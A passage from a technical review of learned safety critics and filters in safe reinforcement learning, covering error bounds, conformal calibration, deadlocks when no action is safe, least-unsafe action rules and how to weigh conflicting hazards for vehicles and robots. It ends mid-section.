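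The same thing happens when a running filter searches for an allowed action. Suppose every action in a state is unsafe, and the filter wrongly accepts one unsafe action in a thousand. If it tries a thousand actions with independent errors, it will accept at least one 63% of the time. This is especially likely when critics conflict, because an action may fail only one critic, and then a single wrong score is enough to let it through. Sampling more actions makes the filter less likely to miss a safe action but more likely to accept an unsafe one.

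### A test with three outcomes

A filter that knows how wrong its critics might be can separate a real conflict from a doubtful one. Let $\hat Q_i$ be the learned score, $Q_i$ the exact one, and $e_i$ a bound on the difference between them. Then there are three cases:

1. An action passes if $\hat Q_i(s,a)-e_i\ge\varepsilon_i$ for every critic.
2. The allowed set is definitely empty if every action has at least one critic with $\hat Q_i(s,a)+e_i<\varepsilon_i$.
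3. Otherwise the case is undecided.

For the car between the obstacle and the truck, the second case depends on each action's worst score when the thresholds are 0 and the same bound applies to both critics.

| Action | Worst score | Highest it could be, bound 0.1 | Highest it could be, bound 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Hold speed | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| Accelerate | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.65 |

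A bound of 0.1 establishes the conflict, but a bound of 0.25 leaves the case undecided, because holding speed might be safe even though no action passes.

If all the bounds equal $e$, it is enough to compute the reserve $R(s)$, the best worst-case learned score, measured from the thresholds. Some action passes if $R(s)\ge e$, the allowed set is definitely empty if $R(s)<-e$, and in between it is undecided whether the set is empty. An ordinary filter that raises its threshold by $e$ to allow for error reports the last two cases the same way. A designer who uses explicit bounds should set the threshold back to 0, or the filter will allow for the same error twice.

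The car's reserve is −0.2 with only three actions. Suppose it can also use intermediate pedal positions, and the scores change linearly between braking and holding speed. The best position is then seven tenths of the way from braking to holding, where both critics give −0.02, so any error bound of 0.02 or more leaves the case undecided. The bound of 0.1 was small enough before only because the car had just three actions. With continuous actions, the filter also has to account for actions it did not sample, for instance by limiting how fast the scores can change between samples.

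If motion is deterministic, the thresholds are 0 and the allowed set has been shown to be empty, then the agent is trapped. But an action that passes every critic may still lead to a trap, as on the road to the fork.

Lower bounds on achievable safety are much easier to obtain than upper bounds. Running a policy in a simulator shows that the level of safety it reaches is achievable, which gives a lower bound. If the policy fails, another might have succeeded, so no number of failed runs can establish the upper bound $Q_i+e_i$.

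Physics sometimes puts an upper bound on what any policy can achieve. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so if braking is its only way to avoid an obstacle 35 metres ahead, no policy can prevent a collision.

Ma and colleagues argue that a cost critic alone can't identify infeasible states, because a better policy might have avoided the violation it predicts. They train another network to output a penalty weight for each state, which keeps growing as long as the policy violates the constraint there. They treat a state as infeasible if its weight exceeds a hand-picked cut-off, which was 2 in their tests. But the weight also grows where a safe policy exists and training hasn't found it yet, so a large weight suggests that a state is infeasible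 without proving it.

### Bounds from ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same job, usually from different random starting weights. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) averages the costs predicted by an ensemble of critics and adds a multiple of the predictions' standard deviation. For safety scores, the equivalent is to subtract that multiple. According to the paper, the extra safety leaves fewer policies to choose from.

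The number of standard deviations used as the error bound can decide the outcome of the test. Suppose five front critics score holding speed at −0.3, −0.25, −0.2, −0.15 and −0.1. Their average is −0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.07. A bound of two standard deviations (0.14) rules out holding speed, but a bound of three (0.21) does not. Disagreement among the critics also doesn't limit their error, because five critics trained on the same data can agree closely and all be wrong about a situation the data never covered.

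Xue and colleagues instead use an ensemble of dynamics models. For each action, their update assumes the worst next state that any model predicts. They prove that the resulting score is no higher than the score under any single model. It is therefore a lower bound on the real score if the real next state is always among the predictions, which they say rarely holds in practice.

Assuming the best predicted next state would give the missing upper bound on the same condition, although Xue and colleagues don't propose this. With discounting, the upper bound would still hold for the true score, because discounting can only raise the score. The lower bound isn't guaranteed to hold, because it applies to the discounted score and the true score may be lower. Both bounds also require the program to solve its equation exactly, which a neural network doesn't do.

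### Bounds from conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses past errors to bound the error in a new case. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, applied it to a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. They took 10,000 states, each from a separate run, let the learned safe policy drive on from each, and recorded how much the critic had overestimated the result. They then sorted these errors and subtracted the 9,401st smallest from every new score, which gave a lower bound on the result that holds 94% of the time.

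The method works for any network, but it assumes exchangeability, which means the new case is as likely as any of the old ones to have appeared at any place in the list. The 94% is an average over all calibration sets and new cases, so it isn't guaranteed for each state. Tabbara and colleagues counted a score that was too low as an error of zero, so their correction gives a lower bound, $Q-e$, but doesn't justify $Q+e$ as an upper bound. Calibrating the other side would only give an upper bound on what their learned policy achieves.

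They trained five critics, each with its own safe policy, and ran each filter 50 times at the 94% level.

| Filter | Correction | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| All five, re-chosen at each step | – | 4% |

The margin is a distance multiplied by ten, and the road is 2 units wide, so the corrections correspond to 4% to 12% of the road's width. The filter with the largest correction had the most violations of the five. Tabbara and colleagues think it switched to its safe policy too early, in situations not covered in that policy's training. Its critic, critic 2, may also have been the worst of the five, since a poor critic needs a large correction.

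The combined filter lets the driver's action through if any of the five lower bounds is positive. Each bound may fail 6% of the time, so the highest one could fail up to 30% of the time. The low violation rate is encouraging, but it isn't guaranteed by each bound holding 94% of the time.

Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the states that arise under a corrected filter differ from those used to calibrate it. In a second stage, they run the finished filter from fresh starting states and count failures. With two failures in 50 runs, the estimated chance of a safe run would be about 94%, provided that later starting states come from the same distribution.

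*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold during operation, based on how much the learned value changes from one state to the next. This limits the average rate of actions that are unsafe according to the learned value, so a critic that is consistently wrong can still satisfy the guarantee. The result of any calibration also depends on the data used. In tests of their image-based filter, Agrawal and colleagues deliberately varied the size of the unsafe region by changing the calibration set.

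### How many safe actions a calibrated filter refuses

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used labels from a simulator to count a safety filter's false refusals. A ball rolls through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The filter receives the ball's position and speed directly but has only camera images from which to detect the block. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows.

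They compared three ways of turning the images into numbers for the filter. The first used the encoder of a world model trained without safety labels, the second added safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trained a separate encoder on safety labels alone. For reference, a fourth classifier received the block's true position. They set each filter's threshold using 598 unsafe actions, and the table gives the share of safe actions each filter refused.

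| Unsafe actions the filter may accept | World model | World model with labels | Separate encoder | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% | 25.9% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% | 9.2% |

Even the best filter rejected about one safe action in six at the 2% level. Five independent critics of that quality would together reject 58% of safe actions.

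Some of the error comes from lost information. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the plain world model treated both scenes alike in every pair, while the filter with a separate encoder judged both correctly in 86% of pairs. But the classifier given the true state refused more safe actions than the filter with the separate encoder, so the classifiers themselves must cause some of the refusals.

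They also grouped similar encodings and actions into cells and counted the safe transitions that share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these to avoid accepting any unsafe transition in the data. They made up 96–97% of safe transitions for the plain world model and 44–46% for the separate encoder. This share depends on cell size, and doubling the number of encoding groups lowered it to 37% for the separate encoder. It is useful for comparing encoders, but it is not a limit on a classifier that can distinguish cases within a cell.

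A joint critic can meet its overall error target and still perform poorly on one hazard. At the 2% level, the filter on the plain world model accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15.3% of those that were unsafe only because of the block. The calibration had pooled all the hazards, so good performance on walls offset poor performance on blocks. Calibrating each hazard separately would have revealed the problem.

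In runs with a planner, false refusals often kept the ball from reaching the goal. Mootz and colleagues looked at 109 episodes in which the block did not separate the start from the goal. With the plain world model's filter, the ball stopped short of the goal without any collision in 61% of them, compared with 22% for each of the other two filters, one using a separate encoder and the other the true state. The 2% guarantee does not strictly cover these runs, however, because the calibration data came from random actions, which differ from a planner's.

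These figures count refused proposals, not empty allowed sets. In any state where braking would keep the ball clear, braking is a safe action, so a filter that scored every action there and rejected them all would be wrong. False deadlocks would therefore be easy to count in the maze.

### Critics with a proof

Verification searches for counterexamples instead of relying on statistics. Li and colleagues prove that a critic is a valid filter if, whenever it accepts an action, the current margin is non-negative and the next state has at least one action that it also accepts. The second condition prevents later deadlocks, because an accepted action never leads to a state with an empty allowed set.

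They write the network and the equations of motion as an optimisation problem, then have a solver look for any state and action that break the conditions. If none exists, the proof covers the whole region, with no assumption about how likely each state is. But the equations must be known, and the networks were tiny, with 2,560 adjustable parameters and three to six inputs.

When a search finds a counterexample, further training lowers the critic's score there, so the accepted set tends to shrink. In all four tasks that Li and colleagues tested, an ordinary network could pass verification only once it accepted nothing. An empty set passes because it contains no accepted actions to check. They avoided this with a network that processes the state and the action separately and multiplies the results. Its accepted set still shrank between the last round of training and the final proof, by 10%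 for a simple vehicle and by 33% for a point moving along a line.

They also computed the exact safe set for the moving point. Before verification, the critic wrongly classified part of the hazard as safe. Afterwards it classified none of the hazard as safe, but its safe set was smaller than the true one. A proof of this kind therefore supports the filter's approvals but doesn't show that its rejections are correct.

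With several critics, proving the conditions for each one separately is not enough. At the fork, exact critics for the tree and the flood would each meet both conditions, and the car would still be trapped. The solver would have to check the second condition for the critics together, verifying that whenever they all accept an action, the next state has an action they all accept.

None of these studies counts how often several learned critics reject every action in a state that is jointly safe. The example of the car between an obstacle and a truck would allow such a count, because the car can escape exactly when the two gaps add up to at least 2 metres. A researcher could train a front critic and a rear critic, then count the states with gaps totalling at least 2 metres in which no speed passes both. The states with a smaller total in which some speed still passes both would include the leaky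 corner, where even exact critics approve, so counting the approvals caused by error would require a comparison with exact critics.

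## Computing the least unsafe action

Whether a deadlock is real or comes from a critic's error, the machine still needs a command at the next step. The usual way of replacing a rejected action can't supply one. It is a projection, which means that the filter looks for the allowed action closest to the proposal $a_0$:

$$\min_a\ \|a-a_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_i(s,a)\ge\varepsilon_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

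If the allowed set is empty, the projection problem has no solution. An optimiser then returns an error code or the point where it stopped, and the agent's next action depends on how the programmer handled that case. Zhang and colleagues point out that projection also doesn't identify which of the rejected actions would do the least harm. A filter needs a second rule that ranks actions when all of them fail.

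### The max-min action

The simplest such rule picks the action whose worst score, measured from the thresholds, is highest:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a\ \min_i\ [\,Q_i(s,a)-\varepsilon_i\,].$$

The reserve $R(s)$ is the score of the least unsafe action. Such an action always exists if the scores vary continuously and every control has a lowest and a highest setting. For the car between the obstacle and the truck, the least unsafe action is to hold speed.

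A filter can also project onto the allowed set while any allowed action remains, then switch to the max-min action. If the max-min action is unique, the switch doesn't cause a jump in the controls, because the last action left as the allowed set shrinks is the max-min action.

One weakness of the max-min rule is that an unavoidable hazard can outweigh all the others. Suppose a collision in front is now certain. Braking scores −0.50 in front and +0.30 behind, and swerving scores −0.49 and −0.45. The rule selects swerving, which improves the front score by only 0.01 and adds a second accident. The rule also treats a score of −0.3 as equally bad for every hazard, but whether it is depends on how the designer scaled the margins. It doesn't distinguish between the two roads at the fork in the two-step trap, because both have a worst score of −1.

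### The action with the lowest predicted risk

For critics that predict failure probabilities, the equivalent is to take the action with the lowest predicted risk. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for simulated insulin dosing and robot navigation. The controller predicts the near-term risk of a violation for each candidate action. It picks the action with the best task value among those with a risk of 0.25 or less. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest risk.

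The second case, in which no dose meets the threshold, may be common. In the insulin tests, the predicted risk was above the 0.25 threshold in 47.6% of steps. Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with a risk computed from the patient's next glucose reading, which exists only for the dose the controller gave. If the 47.6% refers to those doses, then in almost half of all steps no dose met the threshold and the controller used the fallback rule.

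With the risk filter, ten simulated adults spent 82.0% of the time over 14 days in the target glucose range, against 77.3% under PPO, a standard learning method without the filter. They also spent more time with low blood sugar, 4.2% against 2.2%. Results varied widely between patients, and no test isolates the effect of the fallback rule.

With several hazards, "lowest risk" needs a definition. Suppose action A has predicted risks of 0.30 and 0.30 for two hazards, and action B has 0.45 and 0.02. A has the smaller maximum, but B has the smaller sum. The probability that at least one hazard occurs is between 0.30 and 0.60 for A and between 0.45 and 0.47 for B, so either could be safer. If the hazards are independent, the probabilities are 0.51 for A and 0.46 for B, so B is safer.

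### What the first safety critics did

The minimum-risk rule dates back at least to 2020, when it appeared as an implementation detail in two early papers on safety critics. SQRL, the method in *Learning to be Safe*, samples several actions from the task policy and discards those whose predicted failure probability is too high. If none are left, it takes the sampled action with the lowest predicted failure probability. The paper reports that these actions typically steadied the robot and kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the episode.

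Their safety proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that every safe state has an acceptable action. How often the case arises also depends on the threshold. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared SQRL's critic with the exact safety value for a simple system and found that the critic identified most of the safe states only when the threshold was well chosen.

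*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* samples up to 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted risk, whether or not any of them passes the threshold. Taken literally, this rule means the threshold doesn't affect which action the agent takes.

The threshold can also rule out every action. It is $(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V)$, where $\chi$ is the tolerated failure rate and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\chi=0.1$ and a previous rate of 0.04, an action passes if its predicted risk is at most 0.0006. If the previous rate exceeded $\chi$, the threshold is negative and no action passes in any state, because a probability can't be below zero. For example, a previous rate of 0.12 gives a threshold of −0.0002.

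*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) replaces a rejected action with one from a second policy trained to minimise predicted risk. It doesn't check the replacement against the threshold, so it handles a state with a few safe actions the same way as a state with none.

All three methods end an episode at the first failure and record only whether a failure occurred. SQRL and Recovery RL also discount later failures. If every action leads to certain failure, an action that leads to failure after 5 steps has a predicted risk of $0.9^5=0.59$ at $\gamma=0.9$, and one that leads to failure after 10 steps has a predicted risk of 0.35. The minimum-risk rule therefore postpones the failure as long as possible. This gains time during which the situation could change, but the rule ignores how severe the failure will be.

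### Slack variables

When no action satisfies every constraint, control engineers usually soften the constraints. They add a slack variable $\xi_i\ge 0$ to each one, which lets the action fall short of the threshold by $\xi_i$, and they penalise the slack heavily. The problem then always has a solution.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, relax the barrier constraints for robots that control their acceleration, because a robot already moving towards an obstacle may have no acceleration that satisfies its barrier condition. They give each barrier constraint its own slack variable and penalise the sum of the squared slacks, while keeping the limits on acceleration strict.

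The form of the penalty determines how the filter divides an unavoidable violation among the hazards. The earlier car example with intermediate pedal positions, where 0 is full braking and 1 is holding speed, illustrates this when the penalty is so large that distance from the proposed action no longer matters.

| What the filter minimises | Pedal position | Front score | Rear score |
|---|---|---|---|
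| Largest shortfall (max-min) | 0.70 | −0.020 | −0.020 |
| Sum of squared shortfalls | 0.69 | −0.015 | −0.023 |
| Sum of shortfalls | 0.67 | 0 | −0.033 |

Minimising the sum protects the front completely, because moving the pedal changes the front score faster than the rear score. The action that minimises the sum also depends on how many critics there are. If a designer added a second copy of the rear critic, the smallest sum would be at 0.75, where the rear score is 0 and the front score is −0.05, but the max-min action would not change. This matters for learned critics because two of them may cover almost the same hazard under different names.

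### Should uncertainty loosen a constraint?

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, tie the slack to the critic's uncertainty. They train five critics to predict whether a walking robot will stay up over the next few steps. Near the proposed action $a_0$, the filter approximates the safety condition by a linear one, $g^\top a\ge b$, where $g$ is the gradient of the predicted safety with respect to the action. It then solves

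$$\min_{a,\,\xi\ge 0}\ \|a-a_0\|^2+\kappa\,\xi^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g^\top a+\sigma\xi\ge b,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the five predictions. The larger $\sigma$ is, the more violation a given amount of slack buys. With $d=\max\{0,\ b-g^\top a_0\}$ as the proposal's shortfall, the solution is

$$a^{*}=a_0+\frac{d}{\|g\|^2+\sigma^2/\kappa}\ g.$$

If the critics agree perfectly, $\sigma=0$ and the new action satisfies the linear condition exactly. Otherwise a fraction of the shortfall remains:

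$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa\|g\|^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Ju and colleagues set $\kappa=1000$. With a gradient of length 1 and $\sigma=0.3$, the filter leaves less than 0.01% of the shortfall uncorrected, so the slack hardly matters. With a gradient of length 0.01, it leaves 47%. The slack therefore matters mainly when the action has little influence on the predicted safety. At this smaller gradient, it reduces the correction for a shortfall of 0.1 from length 10 to 5.3.

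That makes it more a safeguard against extreme corrections than a solution for an empty allowed set. A large enough action can always satisfy a single linear condition unless $g$ is zero, and the formula includes no actuator limits. With several critics or limited actuators, the allowed set can be empty, but the closed form then no longer applies.

Loosening the constraint when the critics disagree can limit the harm from a bad correction, because the direction of the correction may be wrong and a large move in the wrong direction can be worse than the original proposal. But critics tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, where the task policy is also unreliable. In an example run that Ju and colleagues plot, disagreement peaked just as the predicted safety dropped sharply, so the constraint was loosest when the robot seemed to be in the most danger.

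Their method does both. It also tightens the constraint by using the average of the lowest critic estimates as the safety estimate. Suppose the five critics give probabilities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 of staying up. The mean is 0.63, but the mean of the lowest two is 0.45, which fails a threshold of 0.5. In tests, the method led to fewer falls than either of two baselines, but the tests didn't compare the filter with and without the slack.

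Uncertainty could sensibly tighten the test for accepting an action and limit the size of any correction based on a doubtful gradient. Once every action has failed the test, the filter must still choose which to favour. Suppose the car's score for braking is −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and its score for holding speed is −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score gives −0.32 for braking and −0.40 for holding speed, so the car brakes. Adding one gives −0.28 and 0, so it holds speed. Subtracting seems the better default because it favours actions with less uncertain scores, but none of these experiments tests it.

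### A learned filter that also works without a safe action

Zhang and colleagues designed FAITH to use one rule for both safe and hopeless states. FAITH has a safety critic, a backup actor used to train the critic, and a filter network. The filter network takes the state and the task policy's proposed action and outputs a correction to add to that action. The task policy learns from task reward alone while the filter is running, so it can adapt to the corrections.

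For each training example, the filter network tries to make the following loss small:

$$\|a-a_0\|^2+\lambda\,\max\{0,\ \varepsilon-Q(s,a)\}.$$

The second term, called a hinge penalty, is zero for an action that passes and grows in proportion to the shortfall for one that fails. Training starts with a filter that barely changes the agent's actions and gradually raises $\lambda$. At run time the filter evaluates the network once, with no search.

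If no action passes, the hinge is active everywhere and the loss becomes $\|a-a_0\|^2+\lambda(\varepsilon-Q(s,a))$. A large $\lambda$ then favours the highest score. To see how close the filter gets, let $a_\lambda$ be the action that minimises this loss and $a_Q$ the action with the highest score. Since $a_\lambda$ has the smaller loss,

$$\lambda\,[\,Q(s,a_Q)-Q(s,a_\lambda)\,]\ \le\ \|a_Q-a_0\|^2-\|a_\lambda-a_0\|^2\ \le\ \mathrm{diam}(A)^2,$$

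where $\mathrm{diam}(A)$ is the largest distance between any two possible actions. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the published bound:

$$0\ \le\ \max_a Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_\lambda)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{diam}(A)^2}{\lambda}.$$

For one control between −1 and 1, the diameter is 2, so $\lambda=100$ keeps the filter within 0.04 of the best score. For 29 controls with the same range and $\lambda$, the squared diameter is 116 and the bound is 1.16. The bound applies only to predicted scores and assumes that the network finds the exact minimum of the loss for every input.

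### Braking too late

The sliding point, which engineers call a double integrator, shows how much the rule can help when every action is unsafe. The point starts at position 0.8 and moves outwards at speed 1, with the limit at 1 and a maximum braking rate of 1. Full braking stops it after 0.5 units, at 1.3, so it overshoots the limit by 0.3. Half braking stops it after 1 unit, at 1.8, so it overshoots by 0.8.

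The difference in a critic's scores is much smaller than that, because the critic scores each first action as if the best possible behaviour followed it. If the filter runs 20 times a second, one step of half braking followed by full braking overshoots by 0.325. The scores of the two first actions therefore differ by only 0.025, even though half braking at every step would add 0.5 to the overshoot. An error of 0.025 in the critic is enough to make it unclear which action is better.

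For the same reason, a bound on each step doesn't limit the total harm very well. Suppose the critic is exact, $\lambda=100$, and the task policy always proposes full acceleration outwards. The filter brakes fully at first. But as the point slows down, braking weakly loses less score per step, so the filter gives more weight to the proposal. The point never stops but settles at an outward speed of about 0.4. The loss at each step stays within the bound of 0.04, but over $n$ steps the losses can add up to $n$ times the bound. In this example the drift disappears once $\lambda$ reaches about 1,600.

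Zhang and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change when they varied the largest penalty weight used in training. The table shows their results for the sliding point, whose task reward draws it towards positions outside the limit.

| Penalty weight | Safe runs from feasible starts | Mean overshoot from infeasible starts |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.01% | 0.331 |
| Half | 99.99% | 0.161 |
| Standard | 100% | 0.150 |
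| Double | 100% | 0.150 |

Drift of this kind could explain the collapse at a quarter of the weight, though the paper doesn't investigate the cause. In a second task, where a simulated car drives in circles, 95% of runs were still safe at a quarter of the weight, so the weight a filter needs depends on the task. Doubling the weight reduced reward only slightly in both tasks.

At the standard weight, the mean overshoot matched that of the optimal controller. This is good evidence because the right answer is known, but the problem is easy in one respect. The least harmful action is always full braking, which is at one end of the action range, so the filter only needs to push hard enough in the right direction. When two hazards conflict, the best compromise usually lies between the two ends of the range.

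Replacing the filter network with a search over 1,025 sampled actions, using the same critic and task policy, worked about as well for the sliding point. For the car, the search was safe in 96.9% of runs, against 100% for the network. It was 18 times slower in both tasks. The car has only two driven wheels, so 1,025 samples should cover its actions fairly densely. The search more likely did worse because it picks actions whose scores are mistakenly too high, or because the task policy had adapted to the network. There is no such comparison for the 29-joint humanoid robot, where sampling would be hardest.

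### Tests on a humanoid robot

In the larger experiments, a simulated humanoid had to keep all 31 parts of its body out of marked regions that represented people. Falling over did not count as unsafe. The main baseline was a hand-designed filter that adjusts the walking command as if the robot were a point whose velocity could be set directly. Zhang and colleagues ran this filter at four settings and evaluated every method on 4,096 episodes.

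In the first task, Walking-Avoid, the robot starts at rest outside the regions and follows a walking command. Every start is feasible because the robot could stand still. FAITH was safe in 99.95% of episodes and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. Two settings of the baseline were as safe as FAITH but earned 8% to 11% less. A third setting earned the same return as FAITH but was safe in 99.71% of episodes, with about 12 violations compared with 2 for FAITH.

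The second task, Push-Avoid, is more relevant to the question of what to do when no action is safe. Each episode starts as if someone had shoved the robot, sometimes too hard for it to stay upright.

| Method | Safe episodes | Return | Mean peak penetration, common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.53% | 123.2 | 0.253 |
| Hand-designed filter, safest setting | 84.52% | 115.5 | 0.172 |
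| Hand-designed filter, all settings | 60.11–84.52% | 115.5–117.1 | 0.165–0.175 |
| FAITH | 85.45% | 80.0 | 0.153 |

FAITH had 38 more safe episodes out of 4,096, a difference that could be chance if the episodes were independent. Its return is much lower because the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the protected region. No one explicitly programmed that behaviour, though the reward encouraged the robot to protect its head and hands in a fall.

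The last column covers the episodes in which every method failed, which Zhang and colleagues call common failures. They do not label these episodes physically infeasible, because a better policy might have saved some of them. FAITH's average penetration in this group was clearly smaller than with no filter. It was also smaller than with the baseline's best setting (0.153 against 0.165), but that advantage is less certain. The group contains at most 596 episodes, the number in which FAITH failed, and FAITH's standard deviation was 0.184, so if the episodes are independent, the gap of 0.012 is little more than one standard error. FAITH's standard deviation was also larger than the baseline's (0.133 to 0.146), so FAITH may have had more of the very deep penetrations despite its lower average.

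They also ran the controller on a real Unitree G1 robot standing near boxes. It recovered from a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one, but they report no statistics for these trials. All the experiments use one critic for one kind of harm, so they don't test a conflict between critics. A designer could put the worst score across several critics into the hinge penalty. By the same argument, the filter would then approach the max-min action at the same rate.

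### What "least harm" leaves out

A margin critic scores the worst moment of a violation, regardless of how long the violation lasts. A violation of 0.3 lasting ten steps therefore scores better than one of 0.5 lasting two, although its total is three times as large. A critic trained on the total would score the shorter, deeper violation as better. The right measure depends on the hazard. The total dose may matter more for heat or radiation, while the peak matters more for a fall from a height.

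Scoring by the worst moment also gives the agent no reason to leave the unsafe region once the violation has stopped getting worse. When the sliding point has come to rest at 1.3, staying there and returning to safety both score −0.3, because the current margin is already the minimum, and discounting doesn't break the tie. FAITH's loss then favours the action closest to the proposal. In this task the reward keeps rising until position 2, so an exact filter would hold the point at 1.3 indefinitely. A designer could avoid this by adding a small penalty for time spent in violation.

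The margin also leaves out severity unless the designer builds it in. Zhang and colleagues say they did not evaluate impact severity or human injury. Their simulated robot can enter the marked region, so penetration depth gives some indication of severity. A solid wall would stop the robot at almost the same depth whether it arrived at 0.5 or 2 metres per second, although the faster impact carries 16 times the energy. For solid obstacles, the margin would need to include impact speed. Critics that predict failure probabilities have a similar problem, because a scratch and a wreck each count as one failure.

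Finally, the critic has to rank actions in the states where it has the least training data. A method that ends every episode at the first violation collects no data on which actions the agent could still take afterwards, and an effective filter keeps the agent away from the states just before a violation. Gadipudi and colleagues address this by generating artificial near-collisions and using their filter to compute the right action in each. This requires a filter based on known equations, and a learned critic can't replace it.

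Zhang and colleagues keep old unsafe transitions in the training data and let the backup actor control the agent in some episodes. When they left out the backup actor's episodes, the share of safe runs for the sliding point fell from 100% to 84% on average, with very large differences between training runs. The mean overshoot from infeasible starts barely changed, rising from 0.1499 to 0.1505. This may not carry over to a falling humanoid. Random starts cover the infeasible states well in a system with two state variables, but a falling humanoid can be in far more states than any training run will visit.

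## Deciding which hazard gives way

To identify the least unsafe action, a filter has to weigh one hazard against another, and the critics don't provide the weights. Zhang and colleagues could rank actions by a single predicted peak harm because their robot faced only one kind of hazard. The car between the obstacle and the truck faces two. Braking falls 0.3 short of the rear threshold, and holding speed falls 0.2 short of the front one. Accelerating falls 0.9 short in front, which makes it worse than holding speed whichever hazard matters more, so the critics' scores are enough to rule it out. To choose between braking and holding speed, somebody has to decide how much danger behind the car to accept to reduce the danger in front.

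Every selection rule determines which hazard gives way, whether or not the designer noticed. The table shows the results of applying six rules to the car, first with the original scores and then with every rear score halved.

| Rule | Original scores | Rear scores halved |
|---|---|---|
| Front hazard first | Brake | Brake |
| Rear hazard first | Hold speed | Hold speed |
| Highest sum of scores, equal weights | Brake | Brake |
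| Smallest sum of shortfalls | Hold speed | Brake |
| Max-min action | Hold speed | Brake |
| Best action for the critic with the lowest safety value | Brake | Accelerate |

The front critic accepts only braking. The rear critic accepts holding speed and accelerating, and holding speed has the better front score of the two. The equal-weight sum selects braking, whose total of +0.1 looks safe only because the front surplus of 0.4 outweighs a rear violation of 0.3. Extra room in front doesn't soften a collision behind. The last rule resembles the multi-aircraft filter of Choi and colleagues, which responds only to the most urgent pair. Here the front safety value (+0.4) is lower than the rear one (+0.5), so the filter chooses braking, the best action for the front.

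Halving the rear scores is equivalent to measuring the rear margin in a unit twice as large. No score changes sign, so each critic accepts the same actions as before and the allowed set is still empty. But the worst score for braking is now −0.15, higher than the −0.2 for holding speed, so the max-min action switches from holding speed to braking. Under the last rule, the car accelerates because the rear safety value has dropped to +0.25 and the rear critic now determines the action. Changing the unit doesn't affect the action chosen under either priority order, because each order only compares scores from the same critic.

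In a weighted sum, changing a critic's unit has the same effect as changing its weight. The car brakes if the rear weight is less than 1.5 times the front weight, accelerates if it is more than 1.75 times, and holds speed only in between. If holding speed scored +0.05 for the rear hazard instead of +0.1, no weights would select it, even though neither of the other actions beats it on both hazards. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the drawbacks of weighted sums and adds that good weights depend heavily on the scenario.

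### Putting the scores on one scale

If each critic predicts a failure probability, the scores share a unit, but comparing them directly assumes that every failure is equally bad. It also assumes that the predictions cover the same period and are calibrated, so that about one in ten cases with a predicted risk of 10% ends in failure.

Expected severity multiplies each hazard's probability by its harm, so it does not treat all hazards as equally harmful. Suppose braking carries a 50% chance that the truck hits the car at 2 metres per second, and holding speed carries a 20% chance that the car hits the obstacle at 8 metres per second. Holding speed is better by probability alone, but impact energy grows with the square of the speed. For equal masses, the expected energies of braking and holding speed are therefore in the ratio of $0.5\times 4=2$ to $0.2\times 64=12.8$, and braking is better.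 For an unavoidable collision with a person, *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring the violation by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. For hazards of different kinds, such as a burn and a fall, somebody still has to decide how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of the other. Taking the expectation also assumes that a 1% chance of a hundred injuries is as bad as one certain injury.

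A designer who has no measure of harm can replace each score with its quantile, the share of scores in a reference data set that are lower. If 1% of recorded rear scores are below −0.3 and 5% of recorded front scores are below −0.2, braking has the rarer shortfall, so the car holds speed under the max-min rule applied to quantiles. This method treats equally rare scores as equally bad, which can make a danger look mild just because it is common. If the reference data came from a city where trucks often follow closely, 10% of rear scores might be below −0.3, and the car would brake instead.

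### Selecting by priority

A priority order avoids the need for a common scale. Engineers call it lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A thresholded version treats all scores above the threshold as equal. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it for a driving agent. With the hazards numbered from most to least important, the filter starts with $A_0$, the set of all actions, and narrows it one hazard at a time:

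$$A_i=\arg\max_{a\in A_{i-1}}\ \min\{\,Q_i(s,a),\ \varepsilon_i\,\}.$$

In steps:

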